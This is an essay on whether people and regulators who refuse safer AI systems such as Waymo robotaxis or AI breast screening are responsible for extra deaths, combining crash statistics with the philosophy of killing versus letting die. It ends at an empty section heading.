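# Killing, letting die and statistical lives when people refuse a safer AI system

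## The charge that refusing a safer AI system costs lives

Human mistakes in driving cars, reading scans and choosing treatments kill people. An AI system that made fewer of those mistakes would save some of them. Columnists, investors and doctors have therefore charged that when someone keeps such a system out of use, people will die who would otherwise have lived. They have made this charge mostly about driverless taxis, sometimes about medicine, and occasionally about artificial intelligence as a whole. It raises older questions, such as whether failing to save a person is as bad as killing one, and whether a death matters less when nobody can tell whose it was.

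A safer system is an AI system that would lead to fewer deaths, on average, than people doing the same task. A refuser is any person or body that declines, bans, delays, withdraws or campaigns against such a system.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the broadest version of this accusation. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths "that were preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" a "form of murder". Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, reported the line on the day he published it. According to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*, the causes of death he thought AI could fix include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. "Any deceleration" covers a statute, a boycott and a laboratory's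 own decision to wait, as well as the delay of systems that nobody has built yet. Although Andreessen calls these deaths a form of murder, he does not identify a murderer, and in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*, he describes his enemies as "not bad people" but "bad ideas".

In *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People* (Reason, July 2026; also published in Townhall as *Some Laws Kill*), the columnist John Stossel writes that "politicians who slow the arrival of self-driving cars have blood on their hands". His main target is Luis Sepulveda, a New York state senator who wants a law requiring a human driver at the wheel of every vehicle for hire. Stossel told Sepulveda that his ban would kill more people than famous serial killers had. He compared the roughly 80 people killed by Ted Bundy, Jeffrey Dahmer and John Wayne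 Gacy with the roughly 100 who die on American roads each day. That daily figure covers all cars nationwide, not only the hired cars in New York that the bill would affect. Sepulveda answered that more than 100,000 people could lose their jobs almost overnight, that a robotaxi had struck a child in California, and that he did not believe a human driver would be worse than a machine.

Three weeks later Veronique de Rugy, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, made a milder version of the case in the Los Angeles Times. She began with somebody in Los Angeles who will get home this year and otherwise would not have: "You'll never learn her name." De Rugy drew on the economist Alex Tabarrok, who had asked in Marginal Revolution's *Trial Lawyers Lobby Against Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) who could oppose autonomous cars with "thousands of lives annually in the balance".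 Tabarrok blamed trial lawyers. De Rugy also blamed labour unions, which she thought mattered more, and wrote that delay prolongs the use of "a primitive technology that killed tens of thousands of Americans every year". She attributes the killing to human driving and blames the unions and lawyers only for prolonging it, which is a much weaker charge than murder.

### Four premises

The boosters' case, in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, goes by the name of "straightforward moral arithmetic". Written out, it needs four premises:

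1. The system would lead to fewer deaths than the people who now do the task.
2. Whoever refuses the system is therefore responsible for the extra deaths.
3. That responsibility is killing, or is as bad as killing.
4. The deaths of unknown people count in full.

If all four hold, a refuser whose decision leads to fifty extra deaths has done something as bad as killing fifty people, even without knowing who they were. Zipper (2026), who writes about transport for Bloomberg CityLab, questioned the claims of driverless-car boosters by drawing the same inference from them, that regulations hindering the cars "are effectively killing people".

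The claim about fewer deaths is factual, and it compares what would happen if people accepted the system with what would happen if they refused it. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports over 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have on the same streets, but a refusal leads to more deaths only if people would otherwise have ridden in the cars in place of something more dangerous. The "therefore" in the second premise also needs support. Even if people would have lived had someone chosen otherwise, it doesn't follow that she must answer for their deaths, because many people's choices can be necessary for one death.

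The third premise is true if the refuser kills, or if he only lets people die but letting die is no better than killing. Somebody could accept that refusing is killing and deny that letting die is as bad, or the reverse, since the first claim is about what kind of act a refusal is and the second is about how bad a kind of act is. On the premise that unknown people's deaths count in full, De Rugy's passenger matters as much as a child whose photograph is in the newspaper.

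A critic of the refusers can defend a weaker conclusion, that the refusal is wrong but is not killing. This conclusion doesn't depend on the third premise, because letting someone die can be appalling in its own right. The usual example is a parent who does not feed a child. The unknown deaths don't have to count in full either, but the critic must still show that the lives outweigh whatever the refuser was protecting, such as a taxi driver's living or a city's control of its streets. The stronger conclusion also depends partly on such a comparison, because people accept some killings, such as those in self-defence.

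Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, has made the weaker form of the charge, which doesn't require calling refusal "killing". In a New York Times essay of December 2025, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, he draws a comparison with medical trials. Researchers stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo, and Slotkin thinks driverless cars have reached that point. In May 2026 he and other doctors published a letter, covered in Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). They asked state and local governments to remove "unwarranted regulatory barriers" where the data support deployment, and they singled out efforts to block robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts, Washington state, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. They also asked for stricter federal reporting of safety data from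 every company.

### Doing harm, expected deaths and unknown victims

To do harm is to bring it about through one's own conduct, and to allow harm is to not stop a harm that has another source. When the harm is death, these are called killing and letting die. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of each. In the first, I kill a man by pushing his head under water. In the second, I let him die by not saving him when he is already in deep water and cannot swim. I could have prevented the death in both cases, so knowing that someone could have prevented a death is not enough to tell whether she killed or let die.

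Whether someone kills or lets die is a separate question from what they intended or how certain the death was. A motorist can kill someone without noticing, and a man can let a child drown on purpose in order to inherit. A poisoner who uses small doses kills even if the victim had a fair chance of surviving. Effort does not settle the question either, because throwing a life preserver can be easier than holding back from violence. Hardly anyone who refuses a safer AI system wants anybody dead, and no refuser can be certain that a particular person will die, but on Woollard and colleagues' account, neither fact shows that a refusal is merely letting die.

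Expected deaths are a sum of risks. In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs*, a programme that lowers the chance of death by one in 10,000 for each of 100,000 people saves ten "statistical" lives (100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10). Suppose that in a town of that size the yearly risk of dying on the road falls from three in 10,000 to two in 10,000. Expected deaths fall from thirty to twenty a year. The actual number will still vary from year to year, perhaps to seventeen or twenty-six, and nobody can tell from death records which people the change kept alive. The sum also doesn't show how the risk is spread, since one expected death can mean one person facing certain death or 10,000 people each facing a risk of one in 10,000.

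That is the difference between an identified victim and a statistical life. An identified victim is a particular person known to be in danger or already harmed, even if nobody knows their name. A statistical life is one expected death, or one death avoided, in a group where nobody can say whose it will be. Thomas Schelling brought the contrast into economics. A passage on Econlib retells his example, in which a community will spend millions to get a trapped miner out but balk at spending $200,000 on a highway guardrail that would save one life a year on average.

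When a guardrail is missing, there may at least be a wreck at the bend and a driver whom the guardrail would have stopped. Refusing a safer AI system often leaves unidentifiable victims, who would have lived under the other choice but whom nobody can pick out even afterwards, because crashes happen under both choices and only their number differs. Likewise, De Rugy's passenger gets home safely without knowing that anything saved her.

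We can also judge a choice ex ante, by the risks each person faced beforehand, or ex post, by the harms people end up suffering. A seat belt lowers the risk of death for practically everyone who gets into a car, but very occasionally it traps someone in a burning wreck who would have climbed out without it. Ex ante, that person had as good a reason as anyone else to want the belt, even though it turned out to contribute to their death. A ban on a safer system instead slightly raises the risk for everyone on the road ex ante, and ex post a few people have died because of it, though not even their families know that.

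### The refusers

The accusation covers people who act in very different ways. The most common refuser is the person who keeps driving, whom neither Stossel nor de Rugy accuses of anything. Someone who drives herself home when she could take a robotaxi increases the risk to herself and to people crossing the road.

A doctor who ignores an AI tool has a particular patient in front of him. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and of the medical company Manas AI, said in London in April 2026 that doctors who do not use a leading AI model as a second opinion are "bordering on committing malpractice", as Founded reported. Mock-jury experiments offer some evidence of how jurors might see a related case, in which the doctor overrules the AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes how Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues presented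 participants with two simulated malpractice suits. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that left the patient with irreversible damage; in the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer that killed the patient. When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, participants sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time in the first case and 78.7% in the second, more often than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer sided with the plaintiff when the researchers told them how often the AI was wrong. The participants were judging after the harm had occurred, with an identified victim and an AI that had turned out to be right, and these conditions are about as unfavourable as they can be to someone who refuses a safer system.

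An institution may refuse an AI system by not buying it. The Telugu-language outlet Sakshi, in *ఏఐతో వైద్యరంగం గందరగోళం.. సమస్య ఎక్కడుంది?*, reports that some hospital AI projects stall at the purchasing stage because doctors want sellers to supply the kind of proof from real use that they would demand for a new drug. The doubt is mostly about tools that suggest treatments. AI has been accepted more easily for reading scans, where anyone can check the answer against a clear result. A hospital that declines to buy for this reason is saying that nobody has shown this system to be safer, without denying that a safer system would save lives.

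Regulators and legislators refuse on everyone's behalf, either by withholding permission or by withdrawing it. In November 2026 a bill to allow driverless taxis in the capital failed in a D.C. Council committee on a 3–3 vote. Ibrahim writes in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* that the safety evidence was not the reason it failed. Zachary Parker, who voted no, said he favoured autonomous vehicles but was concerned about existing jobs. The bill's sponsors had already capped the citywide fleet at 800 vehicles.

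California's Department of Motor Vehicles, by contrast, withdrew a permission on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department acted because three robotaxis had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco, all after Waymo had supposedly corrected similar faults in May. Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that the cars still run on ordinary streets, and the department will review the ban when the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Stossel's phrase about politicians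 who slow the arrival of self-driving cars would fit both decisions, though Parker was worried about jobs and the department about road workers.

The last group to face the charge is critics, who have no power over the system and only persuade others. In October 2016, Elon Musk told journalists that if a negative article dissuades people from using an autonomous vehicle, "you're killing people", as The Independent reported. He was complaining about coverage of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which Associated Press' *Tesla CEO* called semi-autonomous, and he expected his self-driving technology to be at least twice as safe as human drivers. Campaigners are critics in this sense too. In *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, Hatlestad (2026), who writes for a climate group in San Diego, calls for a fee on the miles that robotaxis drive empty, public data on where they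 stall, and a local say over them. She does not see herself as trading lives for something else. She points out that Hoboken, New Jersey, has had no traffic death since 2017, and argues that good public transport and slower, narrower streets save lives "no matter who or what is driving".

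## How many lives a refusal costs, and how well that is known

The charge against refusers rests on the claim that the system would lead to fewer deaths than the people who now do the task. For Waymo's robotaxis, there is strong evidence about injuries but little about deaths. Researchers know least about how passengers would otherwise travel, which affects the number of lives lost to a refusal as much as the cars' own safety does.

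### Injuries

Waymo publishes a record of its crashes. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Counting crashes regardless of fault, the company compares its total over those miles with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It reports the totals in the first three rows below as percentages and differences, and the approximate counts are calculated from those figures.

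| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The most striking figure, a 95% reduction, is based on three crashes. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end. De Rugy, who relies on an earlier version of these figures, acknowledges in the Los Angeles Times that the counts are small and cover only mapped city streets. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much harm California's order barring Waymo from freeways will cause.

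Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from state police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the cars run. They counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. Robotaxis spend much of their time in busy districts, where people crash more often, so the researchers weighted each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. They raised the human injury count because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. They made no such correction for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off an airbag, which if anything makes Waymo look worse by comparison. They could not adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

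They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi's record with the first figure would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous as it is.

The same researchers have published their method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that they found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. At 56.7 million miles, they split the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The pattern continues in the data to June 2026, in which Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes where they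 would have had 169. A careful driver can more easily avoid running a red light than being hit from behind.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) mentions critics who object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old ones. They think much of the gain comes from automatic emergency braking, which human drivers can also buy. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, has tested this using insurance claims, which don't depend on whether anybody called the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving the latest generation of cars, the reductions were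 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain very little of the difference.

Waymo was involved in all of this work. A more independent check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined the crashes that driverless-car companies had reported to the federal government from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. The researchers read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver. Over 50 million miles, that was 68% fewer crashes than police recorded for human drivers in the same urban areas. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure, though the method was different.

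The details are more mixed. Waymo's total crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but no lower in Austin, where the sample was small. Its cars collided with cyclists slightly more often per mile than human-driven cars, but there were only three such crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.7 times the human rate. About half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so they had nobody inside to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by as much as its injury crashes. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

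Teoh and colleagues also note that the average for human drivers includes drunk, distracted and aggressive ones, and that beating it does not make a car "safe". But to estimate how many lives are lost when people refuse robotaxis, the right comparison is with the drivers robotaxis would replace, including the bad ones. The average may still be the wrong comparison if passengers would otherwise have ridden with a sober professional. Waymo says there are no public data for comparing its cars with taxis or human ride-hailing across the same range of crashes.

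None of this applies to other companies. Companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo discloses its miles voluntarily, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). If a city turns away a different robotaxi company, nobody outside that company can check whether the city refused a safer system.

### Deaths

In 2025, 36,640 people died on American roads. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so that is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet can easily go tens of millions of miles without a death even if it is no safer than average.

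If fatal crashes happen independently at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*). That chance falls to 5% when *rN* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. So if a fleet has driven *N* miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*N*. At 220 million miles, the total that Waymo (2026) reported for the end of March, this bound would be 1.36 per 100 million miles, which is above the national average. At 271.3 million miles it would be 1.11, about level with the average, so even a record with no fatal crashes would only now be long enough to show that a fleet is at least about as safe as the average driver.

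Waymo cars had been involved in three fatal collisions by late August 2026, and Waymo had not been found at fault in any of them, according to Metzger (2026) in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper's review of Waymo's crash reports, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car struck him and drove off. The third death was in Dallas in August 2026, when an SUV struck a pedestrian and the impact threw him into a Waymo, according to Ardary (2026) in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*.

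These crashes should be counted, even though a human driver in Waymo's place could hardly have prevented them, because the human benchmark also includes people who were stationary when somebody else hit them. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeway, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national figure partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo was in two, not counting the Dallas crash, which happened after the data end. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be in two or fewer by chance about 6% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough to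 test for a difference in fatal crashes.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has long studied the safety of self-driving vehicles, sets a higher requirement. He told The New Republic that nobody will know how Waymo compares with human drivers on deaths until its cars have driven a billion miles. Human drivers would be in about 22 fatal crashes over that distance, so if Waymo's cars were in half as many, the difference would be clear. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace it would reach a billion early in 2030, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

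Koopman is right about what deaths alone can show. But a regulator who has to decide before 2030 can also use injury data, because many of the same kinds of collision both injure and kill. A car that hardly ever hits pedestrians or collides at intersections will probably kill fewer people. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was testing its own product, but the results also suggest that its cars would kill fewer people.

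The size of the reduction in deaths is uncertain. Reading "95% fewer serious crashes" as "95% fewer deaths" assumes that the two fall in proportion. Among human drivers, roughly one in ten of the crashes that seriously injure or kill someone is fatal. By Waymo's definitions, both of its fatal crashes before July 2026 should be among its three serious ones, which would make the proportion two in three. Three crashes are too few to establish a ratio, but they are a good reason not to assume that the human one applies. Two fatal crashes where we would expect six suggest a reduction of about two-thirds, and the injury data suggest about 80%, but either estimate could be far off.

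### What passengers would do instead

To estimate how many lives are lost by refusing robotaxis, we need to know how passengers would travel without them, as well as the death rate per mile. If a passenger would drive herself, a human-driven trip replaces the robotaxi trip, but if she would take the bus, no extra car goes on the road.

The robotaxi also drives further than she does, because it has to reach her first. Hatlestad notes that Waymo's cars drove 121 million miles in California over 18 months, nearly half of them without a passenger. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports a similar share for the third quarter of 2026.

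Suppose that Waymo's fleet drives 200 million miles in a year, close to its recent pace, and half of those miles without passengers. Suppose also that human drivers are in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles and that the robotaxis are in 80% fewer. Waymo's cars would then be in about 0.9 fatal crashes a year. The table shows what a nationwide ban would change, depending on how the passengers would travel instead. It assumes that a bus ride adds no risk, since the bus runs anyway.

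| Without Waymo, its passengers would | Fatal crashes without Waymo | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Use human-driven ride-hailing, with as many empty miles | 4.4 | 3.5 more a year |
| Drive themselves | 2.2 | 1.3 more a year |
| Half drive themselves, half take the bus or stay at home | 1.1 | 0.2 more a year |
| All take the bus or stay at home | 0 | 0.9 fewer a year |

The cars are equally safe in every row, yet in the last row refusing them saves lives, even though they are safer than people at the same task. The first row is the most favorable to Waymo and matches the assumption behind its claim, in a blog update, that its cars prevent a serious-injury crash about every eight days. If the passengers would all have driven themselves, they would have driven no empty miles, and the figure would be nearer one every eighteen days.

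We can apply the same calculation to the bill that failed in the D.C. Council committee, which would have allowed up to 800 robotaxis. Waymo's nearly 4,000 cars average about 50,000 miles a year each, so 800 would drive about 40 million miles a year. Assuming Washington's roads resemble those in Waymo's other cities, stopping a full fleet would lead to about one extra fatal crash every four years if the passengers would otherwise drive, or one every year and a half if they would otherwise use ride-hailing. It would also lead to between four and eight extra serious-injury crashes a year. These numbers are rough, but they are large enough to matter and far smaller than a comparison with the national death toll would suggest.

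Zipper, the transport writer, worries about the lower rows of the table. He said in Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* that robotaxis may lead people to take many more car trips or give up transit, and that enough extra driving would mean "more crashes overall" even if each mile were safer. Waymo mistakenly answers that it would have to increase total driving by over 80% before that happened. If a robotaxi has 80% fewer crashes per mile, each human mile it replaces prevents as many crashes as four additional robotaxi miles add. Whether crashes rise overall therefore depends on how many human miles the cars replace, and a service that replaced none would only add crashes. Still, four to one is a wide margin, and Zipper offers no evidence that robotaxis add close to four miles for each human mile they replace.

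City-wide injury and death totals are almost no evidence of whether robotaxis are safer per mile than human drivers. In San Francisco, Streetsblog reports, traffic injuries rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025 (an increase of 0.4%, not the 2.6% given in the article) and deaths rose from 26 to 27. In Phoenix, 80 pedestrians died in 2019 and 109 in 2023. But Waymo drove only 13.5 million miles without a human driver in San Francisco in 2024. Even if each of those miles had replaced a human-driven one, injuries in the city would have fallen by a few per cent at most, which ordinary year-to-year variation could hide. The totals do count against the claim that robotaxis have already made these cities safer.

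Hatlestad would instead compare robotaxis with slower streets and better transit. Helsinki went a full year without a traffic death, from July 2024 to July 2025, largely by slowing its traffic. No plausible number of robotaxis would have done that for a city so quickly. But slower streets reduce the number of lives lost by refusing robotaxis only if the refusal helps to bring them about. If a city bans the cars and leaves its streets alone, the lives that lower speed limits would have saved can't be counted in the ban's favor. If it could do both, refusing robotaxis still loses the additional lives they would have saved, though there are fewer of these on streets that are already safe. Waymo likewise says that nobody has to choose between them, but sometimes people do, such as when a robotaxi service draws away enough bus passengers that the city cuts the route.

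### Waiting for a better system

Many refusals are delays. In *The Enemy of Good*, a well-known 2017 study, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, modelled how delaying driverless cars would affect the number of lives saved. They compared allowing the cars onto the roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, under many assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. Starting early saved more lives in nearly every case in the short run and in every case in the long run, sometimes by hundreds of thousands. A small improvement adds up over many cars and many years, and the model allowed the cars to keep improving after people began to use them.

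Waymo still cites the RAND study as a reason not to wait. But its own cars are already past the 75% mark on injuries, so a city considering Waymo today does not have to decide whether to accept a car that is barely safer than a person, though it may face that decision with a newer company.

A bad start can also stop a programme altogether. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut the programmes down. If allowing a marginal system leads people to reject a much better one later, the early start may result in more deaths. Software also does not improve steadily. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they had illegally passed stopped school buses, and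 Streetsblog reports that they kept doing so after an update. Koopman concludes more generally that a big change to software can bring new problems.

The cars have spread slowly, too. The New Republic cites a forecast by S&P Global Mobility that autonomous vehicles will make up 0.5% of the American light-vehicle market by 2035. Estimates of the deaths caused by delay differ most over whether it affects only today's fleet or the technology's whole future. Taking today's fleet off the road for a year would lead to a handful of deaths, but pushing back the whole future of the technology by a year would lead to as many as a mature fleet would prevent in a year, which could be thousands. A national ban might push back the whole technology. A committee vote in one city probably has an effect closer to pausing today's fleet, because companies can go on learning elsewhere.

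### A trial of AI in breast screening

Medical researchers can assign people to an AI system at random, which road-safety researchers have not done. Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues did this in the MASAI trial, which enrolled about 106,000 women having routine mammograms in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read most of the scans and two read those it scored as riskiest, with the AI's marks to guide them.

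Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the control group, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. The final results, published in the *Lancet* in January 2026, covered cancers diagnosed in the two years between screenings, which are often aggressive ones that a scan missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be chance, but the results were enough to show that AI-supported screening was no worse.

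The trial did not measure deaths. Finding a cancer earlier saves a life only if earlier treatment works better, and some cancers found by screening would never have killed anyone. Researchers would have to follow a very large number of women for many years to detect a difference in deaths. A hospital that declines this system is therefore probably missing cancers it could have found, but nobody can yet say how many of its patients will die as a result, or whether any will. The number would also depend on who reads the scans now. The trial compared the AI with two radiologists, but in the United States a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

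## Killing, letting die and preventing a rescue

An exact count of the people who would have lived under another choice would not show that anyone had killed them. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard compares two cases. In the first, a mountain rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to hospital, and they will die if she is late. She sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder, and drives on without helping him. In the second, the boulder is blocking the road, and she pushes it towards Charlie because she can't get through in time any other way. The two injured men live and Charlie dies in both cases, but it seems clear that she lets him die in the first and kills him in the second.

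Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes killing from letting die. They also disagree about whether this difference makes killing worse, but that is hard to settle without knowing what the difference is.

### Movement and intention

Whether people kill or let die does not seem to depend on whether they move. The worker is moving when she drives past Charlie and lets him die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a donor who phones her attorney to cancel a payment that would have fed a starving child, and she too seems to let the child die. People can also kill without moving. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagines a man who finds himself sitting on a woman's chest. If he moves at all, she will be able to breathe, but he stays where he is and she suffocates. Not everyone accepts these verdicts, but anyone who rejects them has to explain why they seem right.

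Intention doesn't determine what counts as killing either. The worker who pushes the boulder only wants to clear the road, and she would be delighted if Charlie wriggled free. She kills him even though she only foresees his death and doesn't intend it.

### Sequences and actions

Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article on abortion began the modern debate, distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how a person is related to the chain of events that ends in the death. A person does harm by starting the chain, or by keeping it going when it would have stopped. A person allows harm by not stopping the chain when they could, or by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it, which Foot called "enabling". So the worker does harm by sending the boulder towards Charlie, and allows harm by leaving Charlie in the path of a boulder that was already rolling.

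Warren Quinn, another philosopher, found a case that doesn't seem to fit. A man usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. He lets the neighbour die, but it seems odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger when the man left.

Woollard replies that the timing can't matter. Someone who knows that a boulder will crush Charlie in a few hours and leaves him there lets him die, just like someone who drives past while the boulder is rolling. Woollard reads Foot as requiring the chain of events to be independent of the agent, whether or not it has already begun. But "independent" can't mean that the agent's conduct makes no difference to it, because if Charlie would have died in exactly the same way whatever the agent did, it would be odd to say that the agent allowed his death. Foot never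 explained what other kind of independence she meant, so her test is incomplete.

Quinn's own test is whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or a failure to act. The worker who drives past Charlie is acting, but her driving explains his death only because it explains why she did not free him. Her failure to free him is the more direct contribution, so she allows the harm.

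Quinn made an exception for some objects that do what a person wants. Suppose I am on a train heading towards drowning people I want to save, and I see someone tied to the track. I could stop the train, but I let it run so that I can reach the drowning people. Quinn thinks I kill the person on the track, because the train is acting on my behalf. If I had left it running for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, I would only have let the person die. The exception makes the distinction between killing and letting die depend partly on the agent's purposes, which otherwise seem irrelevant to it.

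Bennett objected that Quinn never explains what counts as an action. We could describe pushing the boulder as failing to leave it where it was, and we need some reason to reject that description. Quinn's test also implies that the donor does harm when she phones her attorney, since the call is an action. Quinn thought cases of withdrawn aid might need "special amendments" to his account, but he never supplied them.

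### What would have happened otherwise

Another approach is to ask whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. Shelly Kagan, a critic of the whole distinction, considered this test. If the worker had never existed, nobody would have pushed the boulder at Charlie, but he would still have been in the path of the one already rolling.

Kagan's own counterexample is about two royal brothers. The younger squanders his inheritance and begs for food from the elder, who is now king. The king refuses, and his brother starves. If the king had never existed, the younger brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so the test implies that the king killed him, when he plainly let him die. Asking instead what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently doesn't help. If I watch someone drown when I could have saved her, she would have lived if I had behaved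 differently, so that test counts me as killing her, and it would count every other case of letting die as killing too.

On Bennett's test, an agent is positively relevant to a death if most of the ways she could have moved would have avoided it. If most of them would have led to it, she is negatively relevant, which is roughly what we mean by allowing. Someone who salts a slug is positively relevant to its death, because most of the ways she could have moved would not have covered it in salt. If a car crushes the slug while she stands nearby, she is only negatively relevant, because most of the ways she could have moved would not have rescued it.

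Quinn answered with two cases about a man called Henry. In one, if Henry keeps still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Any movement would prevent this. In the other, any movement will trigger a motion detector and set off the bomb. By Bennett's count, Henry does harm if he sits still while the dust settles and allows harm if he waves an arm and triggers the detector, which is the reverse of what most people would say.

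Bennett replied that people are relying on a rule of thumb. Someone has to rig a situation carefully before keeping still is almost the only way to bring about a death, so we naturally assume that a person who keeps still is allowing whatever happens. He also thought we would see Henry as doing harm if Henry had to strain to hold himself still. The man on the woman's chest gives this reply some support, because his keeping still does seem to be killing. But the reply doesn't explain why waving an arm and setting off a bomb should ever count as allowing harm.

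Frances Howard-Snyder devised a more damaging case. An assassin named Sassan is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching and will shoot Victor himself if Sassan hesitates. Sassan could shoot Baxter instead, but he shoots Victor. Nearly everything Sassan could have done would have ended with Victor dead, so his part in the death is negative by Bennett's test, even though he fired the bullet. Bennett answered that Victor would at least have died slightly later if Sassan had not fired, and that Sassan is positively relevant to Victor's dying when he did. But Howard-Snyder could change the story so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at exactly the same time.

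*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* traces the problem to the assumption that people do or allow harm only if they make the difference to whether it happens. Sassan kills Victor even if Victor was certain to die. Likewise, a torturer can't say that he merely let his victim die because a colleague would have killed the victim in his absence. Whether someone else would have caused the death is therefore a poor test of who killed, though it matters a great deal to how many people died.

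### Woollard's substantial facts

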